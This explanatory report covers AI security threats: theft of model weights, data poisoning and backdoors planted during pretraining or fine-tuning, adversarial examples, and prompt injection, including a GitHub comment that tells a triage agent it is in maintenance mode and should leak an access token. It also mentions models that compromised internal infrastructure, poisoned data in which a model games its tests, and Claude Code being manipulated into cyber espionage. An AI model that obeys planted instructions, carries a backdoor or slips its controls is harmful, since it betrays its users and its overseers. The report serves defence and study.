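Access to a model's weights is hard to prevent because many computers need them, both to answer customers and to run researchers' experiments. An attacker could steal an engineer's password, exploit a flaw in the server software or recruit an employee. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* warns that an insider could also use one of the company's own AI models to hand over its weights. Encryption protects a stored file, but a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls the server may be able to copy them from memory.

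The size of the file offers some protection. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. At 100 megabytes a second, the transfer takes

1,000,000 MB ÷ 100 MB/s = 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes

A thief who can accept a slightly worse model could first round the weights to half a byte each, which would reduce the file to 250 gigabytes and the transfer to about 42 minutes.

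Developers can limit how fast data leaves a server, because the text a chatbot sends is tiny compared with the model's weights. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second sends only about 40 kilobytes of text a second. If its traffic were capped at that rate, stealing a terabyte of weights would take about 290 days. An intruder who controlled 100 such servers could split the file between them and finish in about three days, so developers also have to monitor the servers' combined traffic. Network limits don't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a portable drive.

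Weights can also leak after a developer shares them with outsiders. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum.

### RAND's security levels

In 2024 Nevo, Lahav and others published *Securing AI Model Weights* for RAND, an American research institute. They described 38 ways to attack the weights and defined five levels of security according to the attackers that each should be able to stop:

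| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Attackers' budget, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

Level 3 may not be enough for a leading model, because a state that spent $10 million on a successful theft would still save most of the cost of developing the model. The RAND team thought level 5 was out of reach in 2024 and would require years of work and help from governments.

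Developers' public statements do not always correspond exactly to RAND's security levels. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures, which included limits on outgoing data, were meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That puts its target at roughly level 3 or a little below. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but a recommendation does not show which level the company has reached.

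OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure in July 2026, in an incident that also affected Hugging Face. Software that can break through internal barriers could help someone reach a model's weights, though this incident was not weight theft. The publication Transformer calls AI companies' cybersecurity "lacking, to put it mildly".

### Laws on model theft

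Breaking into a company's computers and taking a secret file is a crime in the United States. The law on extraction is less clear. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that courts have yet to settle whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. It argues that the law against unauthorised computer access fits better, because the companies doing the extraction used fraudulent accounts, but American prosecutors would struggle to enforce either law against people in China.

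In April 2026 the Trump administration promised to crack down on foreign companies that exploit American models, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill from the same month that would require the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models and to consider sanctions against them. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

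A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would give NIST 180 days to work with companies on a definition of distillation attacks and voluntary standards for preventing them, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026). It would impose no penalties. In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, Johnson (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors argued that such attacks reward stealing over innovation.

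The government could act without a new law by adding companies to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. Just Security recommends this as the first step against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. As of June, the Commerce Department had held off listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, although a government committee had judged the company a security risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities*. Listing may not deter extraction, since Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 and still ran its campaign against Claude in the summer of 2026.

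### How much does theft matter?

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids most of the cost of development and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer can't monitor how the thief uses the model or cut off access.

An extracted copy is less dangerous than the original because it lacks some of the original's abilities, but Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to copies either. Its research also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if its training exchanges hardly mentioned those subjects. That finding would make extraction a safety problem as well as a commercial one. However, Anthropic describes the research only briefly and has a commercial interest in stopping cheaper competitors. It also used its February disclosure to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

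One objection is that nearly everyone distils. Lambert calls training on other models' outputs perhaps the most useful method AI researchers have for making day-to-day improvements, and says that developers took no action against small model builders who broke the same terms of service. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help train its own model. But Moonshot publishes that model's weights for others to use, so it is reasonable to treat this case differently from distillation through thousands of accounts opened with false identities and stolen cards, even if the training technique is the same.

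Critics also accuse the developers of hypocrisy. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). Music publishers are suing it over song lyrics (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*). Just Security replies that authors can sue an American company in American courts, and that the government has an interest in keeping advanced AI from China's military whatever the developers did. The charge weakens Anthropic's moral complaint, but a stolen model is no less dangerous because its developer trained it on pirated books.

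Distillation also has a technical limit. The best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, and Lambert explains that a model has to learn this way from its own attempts. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts, so the copier still needs a great deal of computing power. But Anthropic found Xiaomi using Claude to generate material for reinforcement learning and Zhipu using it to judge the outputs of its own models, so another company's model can still make the process cheaper.

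The most serious objection is that a thief might gain little. Anyone can already download a powerful model and remove its safeguards, so the added risk from theft depends on how much better the stolen model is. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If that gap persists, a thief who steals a released model gains a lead of about three months over the best open-weight model.

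The gap may be longer than three months where it matters most. Lambert says that Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes their models appear a little closer to the leaders than they are. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If cyber abilities double every eight months, as AISI has found for some of them, a lead of six and a half months makes the leading models about 1.8 times as capable in this area, compared with 1.3 times for a three-month lead.

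The three-month gap may also be small partly because of extraction. The American agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Nobody has published a measurement that settles this. If the official is right, the small gap isn't evidence that copying does little harm, because copying helped narrow it.

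The comparison with released models also leaves out the stronger models that developers keep for internal use, including test versions without safeguards. A spy would probably want these most. A thief could not extract them through a public chatbot, and they may have no open-weight equivalent yet. The case for guarding weights is therefore strongest before release and weakens as open models catch up.

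## How can attackers corrupt or hijack a model?

An attacker may want to change what the hospital's model does rather than copy it. They can poison the training data, give the trained model adversarial examples, or use prompt injection against an agent that reads outside material such as referral letters.

### Poisoning with 250 documents

Developers first train a language model on text from the public web (pretraining) and then train it further to act as an assistant. An attacker can therefore try to poison the model by planting text where the developer will collect it, without access to the developer's computers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that posting on public discussion pages is one way to do this. Whether the text reaches the model depends on how the developer filters what it collects.

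Earlier research assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest processed more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

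The researchers tried to plant a simple backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. They measured gibberish by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

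The table compares a fixed share of 0.1% with a fixed count of 250, using the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Model's weights | Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 23,800 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,300 | 0.0003% |
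| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 154,800 | 0.00016% |

When an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, the attacker's work stays the same as the training data grows, while the developer has more text to check. Larger models would be safer if the attack needed a fixed share of the data, because the attacker's work would then grow too. Only about one token in 620,000 in the 13-billion-weight model's training data came from a poisoned document.

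Each poisoned document changes the weights to make gibberish more probable after the trigger. The clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so it probably does little to undo that link. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text to learn the behaviour, because packing many poisoned examples into the same update made each one less effective.

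They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They planted a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B that made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate. They got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

In its own account of the study, Anthropic argues that the findings help defenders more than attackers. A poisoner's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could add more poisoned text by making that page longer. The poisoner also has to act first, and the developer can then inspect the data and test the model. Anthropic therefore calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". But nobody can read 260 billion tokens, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger may find nothing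 wrong with the model.

### Backdoors that survive later training

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training on clean data. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker when the user's request contained the trigger, an ordinary-looking file path.

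The agent with 4 billion weights issued that command for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% at 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. A request counted as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, so an agent that issued it in only 8% of attempts would score about 93%. Even a low rate per attempt can be enough for an attacker, because an agent in daily use may meet the trigger many times. The poisoned agents almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they did ordinary tasks as well as clean agents did, so a normal test of ability would not reveal the backdoor.

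The attack was much weaker with fewer poisoned documents. The researchers tried 2,500 with a different trigger, a rare string that the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it. The 4-billion-weight agent issued the command for 1.4% of requests, a result from a single training run. The 250 documents that were enough to make a model produce gibberish are therefore a poor guide to how many it would take to hijack an agent.

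### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Extra clean data made little difference in the 250-document study, but in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which the attack worked only after they added clean data. They told an open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, it never answered in German.

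The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the task (continuing a list) with the name. Nothing in the data shows which of the two goes with German, and training tends to link German with the task, because that takes a smaller change to the model. The test questions don't involve lists, so the German never appears. The clean examples contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. A simplified statistical model gives the share of the trait that a trained copy shows when it meets the trigger:

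share = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n꜀ the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists a new link with the task and with the name. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, the formula gives:

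| Clean examples | Predicted share of the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 76% |

The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the shape of the curve, so the match between 76% and the measured 72% is not evidence for the explanation. The explanation also predicts that unrelated clean data (q = 0) would not help, which is a better test. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared.

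A small image classifier behaved similarly. The researchers took 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, added a white patch to each and labelled them as 7. A network trained on these mistook 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for 7s. The figure rose to 60.5% when the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. In principle, a hospital could buy a small set of doctored scans, find little wrong with a model trained on them alone, and then unknowingly create the backdoor by adding its own clean scans.

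The effect was weaker for harmful behaviour in a language model. In the poisoned examples, a model gamed the test for its task under a prompt that told it to care only about passing. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3% before. When the training data also included ordinary answers, the figure was 15.7%.

Clean data does not always have this effect. One model learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data, and when very little of the data was poisoned, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor. But a developer who screens each dataset separately could miss a backdoor that appears only when the datasets are combined.

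Neither this work nor the 250-document study shows how easily someone could poison a leading commercial model. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on their own poisoned data and did not test pretraining. Souly and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion weights, and their pretraining backdoors only made the models output gibberish or switch languages. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they trained all three model sizes on the same amount of text, while developers usually train larger models on more. Many developers also add a phase of high-quality data after pretraining, and nobody knows how well this kind of poison would survive it.

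### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example leaves the weights alone. The attacker needs control over an input at the moment of use, and has to alter every further input as well. Suppose x is an X-ray, y its correct label and f the model. The attacker looks for the change δ that

maximises L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

L is the model's loss on the altered X-ray, and ε is the most that any pixel may change, kept small so that a radiologist won't notice.

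The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a score above zero means pneumonia, and the X-ray has only four pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. With ε = 0.1:

| Pixel | Weight | Original brightness | Altered brightness |
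|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The original score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.7 − 1.0 = 0.5, which means pneumonia. The altered score is 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.1, which means healthy. The score falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.1 × 6 = 0.6.

A change of 0.1 might be visible, but real images have many more pixels, so a smaller change to each one is enough. With 10,000 pixels and weights of 0.05 or −0.05, the absolute values of the weights add up to 500, so an ε of 0.01 lowers the score by 5. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), a drop from 2.5 to −2.5 takes the probability of pneumonia from 92% to 8%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.05. A model can therefore classify a grainy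 scan correctly and still fail on one that an attacker has altered almost invisibly.

A deep network often behaves almost linearly over very small changes to its input. The attacker calculates how the loss changes with each pixel, much as training calculates how it changes with each weight, then changes the pixels slightly and repeats. This requires the model's weights. Without them, an attacker can estimate the same information from many queries, or build a substitute model and find examples that fool it, which often fool the target too.

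The attack can fail if compression, printing or a different camera angle destroys the finely tuned changes. The attacker may also have an easier option. Someone who can edit a scan in the hospital's files could replace it with another patient's scan and fool the radiologist too.

### Why few defences lasted

Researchers described adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013 and have since proposed many defences. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had accepted. Seven relied on disrupting the calculation that attackers use to choose their changes to an input, without removing the model's weaknesses. The three researchers calculated the changes in other ways and defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and others got past thirteen more defences by designing an attack for each.

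The defenders had usually tested against existing attacks, while the attackers could study the defence first. Such attackers are called adaptive. A failed attack shows only that one method didn't work, and nobody can try every possible change. If each of 10,000 pixels can go up or down by ε, there are 2^10,000 combinations, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Mathematical proofs can cover all of these at once for some models, but usually only for small changes and with some loss of model accuracy. They also cover only the kind of change specified in the definition, so a proof about slightly altered pixels doesn't cover a rotated image or a sticker in the corner.

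Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have lasted. The developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. This makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. It also takes much more computing power and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so a hospital would have to accept more missed tumours every day in exchange for protection against an attack that might never happen.

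### Why prompt injection works

A language model takes instructions in plain English, so a prompt injector doesn't have to calculate anything or know the model's weights. They only need to put text where the system will read it, and they may never deal with the hospital or its agent directly.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for something else, such as a name. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command separately from the contents of the field. The database then treats whatever is in the field as data, even if it looks like a command.

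A language model has no equivalent separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the referral letter all become one sequence of tokens, and the model uses the whole sequence to predict the next token. Developers can mark where the letter begins and ends, and train the model to ignore instructions inside it. This makes the model less likely to obey those instructions but doesn't rule it out, whereas the database follows a fixed rule. David C describes a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the applicant for interview.

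He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that a less privileged outsider can trick into using its privileges. He thinks this risk, unlike that of SQL injection, may never go away completely.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, describe a real attempt to hijack an AI agent on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. In July 2026 someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report about a Google project, with a comment that GitHub doesn't display to people but that an AI agent receives in full. They addressed the comment to the agent that checks for duplicate reports, claimed that the agent was in a maintenance mode and told it to copy the project's access token to a place from which the token could leak.

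An injection's effect can also outlast the session. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page planted a fake travel provider in an assistant's long-term memory. The assistant later recommended that provider as if it were trusted.

### How common is it?

Google searched for known injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. A model then sorted the matches and people checked the results. Many of the matches were pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, or attempts to promote a business. Others were meant to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, mostly with crude methods.

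Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's post gives no counts, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive also leaves out most social media. Forcepoint looked for live attacks in the same period and found more serious attempts. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), one page contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money.

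In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, or about eight in a million. Site operators had planted about 80% of the injections themselves, often to protect their content or detect AI visitors, so most were not attacks by outsiders. In the full collection, which included other sources, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the cases.

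Nakibly and Babo examined about 143 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub. They found hidden text addressed to AI in 2,281 of them, but only 43 were attacks, or one in every 3.3 million items examined. More than half of the attacks targeted the project's own agents for sorting reports, reviewing code or running tests. About two thirds of the hidden messages came from projects coordinating their own agents, and some of these recorded that a change had passed review. This creates another weakness because anyone who can comment can imitate such a message, although the researchers found no attacker who had copied a project's real format.

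These figures may be too low, because searches for known phrases miss attacks that use other words or languages, or too high, because the searches also pick up people who are only discussing attacks. When Nakibly and Babo tried a phrase search on a month of GitHub posts, 116 of the 123 remaining candidates were false alarms, so they searched for hidden text instead. Their main search covered only one way of hiding text, but that method accounted for almost all the cases in a separate check of project description files.

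The attempts usually fail against current models. Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on pages containing injected instructions, in 5,200 trials. When the models received the pages as plain text, they obeyed the instructions in up to 8% of trials, and smaller models were the most vulnerable. When the page's structure was preserved, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%, probably because the structure shows that a sentence comes from a hidden comment or a heading. Many systems, including the one in Forcepoint's travel demonstration, remove this structure before the model reads the page.

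Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks against five recent models, using imitation tools. Four models never obeyed, but GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, at least partly carried out eight (19%). Companies tend to choose small, fast models for agents that process every incoming message, so the weakest models may be the most exposed to attacks. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models, returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases. This stopped the attack but also the legitimate task, which might be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt a hospital's scheduling.

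The evidence so far suggests that serious attempts are rare and often clumsy. That fits with how few of O'Reilly's respondents named prompt injection as a main concern, but current attacks are a weak basis for predicting the next few years. Google expects attacks to become more common and sophisticated as agents become more capable, which makes them more valuable targets. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were already developing tools for these attacks.

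### Teaching models to resist

Developers can train a model to prioritise their own instructions, mark outside content as data, or use a second model to detect attacks. David C thinks these methods are worth using because they make attacks harder, but he warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection. He is particularly sceptical of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword the same instruction endlessly.

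As with adversarial examples, defences generally do much worse against adaptive attackers than against a fixed set of old attacks. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Google's security staff do not expect a permanent fix (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

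Even a good defence may fail if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose a hospital's agent resists 99% of injections and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 100 letters has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts also give the hospital more chances to notice, so David C recommends logging what the agent reads and does, and investigating failed tool calls.

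### Limiting the damage

The NCSC advises assuming that some injections will succeed and using ordinary software, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement, to limit what the agent can then do. An agent can leak patient records, for example, only if it can access them, reads the attacker's text and can send data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak, whatever the attacker's text contains.

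David C favours a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes material from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An outside doctor can ask a hospital for an appointment but can't open other patients' files, so an agent reading that doctor's letter shouldn't be able to open them either. The rule is somewhat inconvenient, because the agent may need those files for its next task and would have to start again without the letter in its context.

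Another option is to separate the untrusted content from the tools. One model, with no tools, reads the letter and fills in a form with a patient number, a department and a preferred date. Ordinary software checks that each entry has the right format, and a second model, which never receives the letter, books the appointment. The form has no field for an instruction to email patient files. The letter can still contain a false date or the wrong patient number, though, and the method doesn't suit tasks that need the full text, such as drafting a reply.

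Human approval can catch some of what remains if the person sees exactly what the agent is about to do. A nurse can't spot an invisible instruction in a letter, but she would probably object if she saw that the agent was about to send 400 records to an unknown address. If she has to approve 200 harmless bookings a day, though, she may soon stop reading them, so it makes sense to ask her only about actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo.

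Removing hidden text takes less effort, and when Nakibly and Babo replayed the successful attacks, it stopped all of them. But it would also remove the hidden messages that projects write for their own agents, and it does nothing about visible instructions.

Limiting what an agent can do also helps against backdoors. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments with few privileges and requiring confirmation for risky operations, because a poisoned agent still has to issue a command to do damage. The same limits apply when an agent oversteps its authority without an attacker's involvement.

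David C advises that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model. A hospital might accept that risk for an agent that proposes appointment times, but not for one that can change prescriptions.

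## How much does AI add to what malicious people can do?

A fraudster who asks a chatbot to write a fake hospital bill doesn't need to poison or hijack the model, because it does what its user asks. But fraudsters wrote fake bills long before chatbots existed, so the total harm from crimes that involve AI overstates what AI contributes. Marginal risk is the harm AI adds beyond what people could cause without it.

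### Calculating marginal risk

If p₀ is the probability of some harm in a given year without AI, p₁ the probability when AI is available, and H the size of the harm, then

marginal risk = (p₁ − p₀) × H

For a common crime, the number of successful crimes replaces the probability. Suppose fraudsters phone a million people a year and pretend to be a hospital's billing office. Without AI, 1% of the calls succeed and each success costs the victim $2,000, a total of $20 million. If AI-generated voices raise the success rate to 1.5%, the marginal risk is

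1,000,000 × 0.005 × $2,000 = $10 million a year

Now suppose that the chance of a mass-casualty attack is 1 in 10,000 a year without AI, and that the attack would do harm worth $100 billion. If AI multiplies the chance by u (the uplift), the marginal risk is (u − 1) × $10 million. All these figures are invented, but they show how much depends on u:

| Uplift u | Yearly chance of the attack | Marginal risk of the attack | Marginal risk of the fraud |
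|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | $0 | $10 million |
| 1.4 | 0.014% | $4 million | $10 million |
| 2 | 0.02% | $10 million | $10 million |
| 5 | 0.05% | $40 million | $10 million |

The attack ranks above the fraud only if u is greater than 2. AI can also add harm by increasing the number of attempts. If it left the fraudsters' success rate at 1% but doubled the number of calls by making them cheaper, it would add $20 million, twice as much as the better voices did.

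### Cyberattacks since 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company noticed in mid-September 2025. The attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into attacking about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic attributes the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). TechTalks' *How Anthropic discovered and blocked an AI-orchestrated cyber attack* (2025) reports that Claude did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at critical decisions, but that the attack succeeded in only a small number of cases.

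The 80–90% figure measures saved labour. If skilled staff were the only constraint, a group that did 10–20% of the work itself could run five to ten times as many operations. A state can already afford skilled hackers, so the marginal risk from this one campaign may have been small, but criminals with fewer staff have more to gain.

By autumn 2026 criminals had similar tools. On 24 November Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", in which AI agents probe a network for weaknesses. Security testers built these tools to find holes before criminals did, but attackers now combine them with cheap open-weight models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The best-known framework, Artex, was reportedly used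 in an attack on the European Commission in October. The security company Infrawatch has tracked such frameworks on 8,105 machines (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*), although some of those may belong to legitimate testers.

Japan has some of the clearest figures, because companies there must report breaches of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. According to *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com, the commission received 830 reports in the first 16 days of October 2026, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 7 a day from April to June. The total since April had reached 2,094, compared with 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year.

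The rise is much too large to be chance, but nobody has established how much of it AI caused. *Double Trouble* describes AI's role in many of the breaches as likely, without giving a count. A single attack on a cloud provider can also affect many companies, each with its own report to file. In early October, ransomware at IDC Frontier, a SoftBank subsidiary, disabled services for 495 companies and public bodies, according to The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*. (A disabled service is not necessarily a data breach, so these clients may not appear in the commission's figures.)

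On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the bureau named no culprits and announced no arrests. American officials increasingly suspect that hackers affiliated with China used Artex to break into an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and the Agriculture Department, according to *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* (Hindustan Times), which cites The New York Times. US agencies have not publicly confirmed the Chinese link, and China denies it.

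### Did the attackers need AI?

The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses exploited in the autumn attacks were new, and that the tools gave attackers no ability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The agents mostly look for leaked or default passwords, badly configured systems and similar oversights. They work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, so they can find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

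This is consistent with the "marked rise", because an old method can do much more damage when there are more attempts, as in the example of the cheaper phone calls. It also means that a hospital can reduce most of this marginal risk with measures it should have taken anyway.

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell how much AI contributed to an attack. The day after the theft, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported no evidence that the attackers had used AI. Binance's first investigation then described an operation that began in June. North Korean hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to compromise two engineers' computers, and later drained the money through a third engineer's. On 20 October they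 also used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that this tool was the only new part of the attack (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). The other steps relied on a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and an engineer's overly broad permissions, and "none of it required a model". Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity during video calls, so he has a commercial reason to stress fake interviews, but the steps he lists are indeed old. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, put more weight on AI. He told the Oxford Union that the crypto industry suffers three or four hacks a day as AI aids attackers (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*).

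Segal's argument shows that people could have carried out those steps without AI, but AI may still have made them quicker or cheaper. The internal tool added little if the attackers had another way to reach the two computers. If they had no other way and needed those computers, much of the $6.3 billion could count as marginal harm. That harm would have come from an AI system the victim had installed, so keeping criminals away from powerful chatbots would not have prevented it.

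A controlled trial directly measures how much AI adds by including a group without it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports one run for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 people, half of them with access to AI, tried to carry out three simulated attacks from start to finish. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant. The novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, which suggests that AI helped them more with getting started than with finishing.

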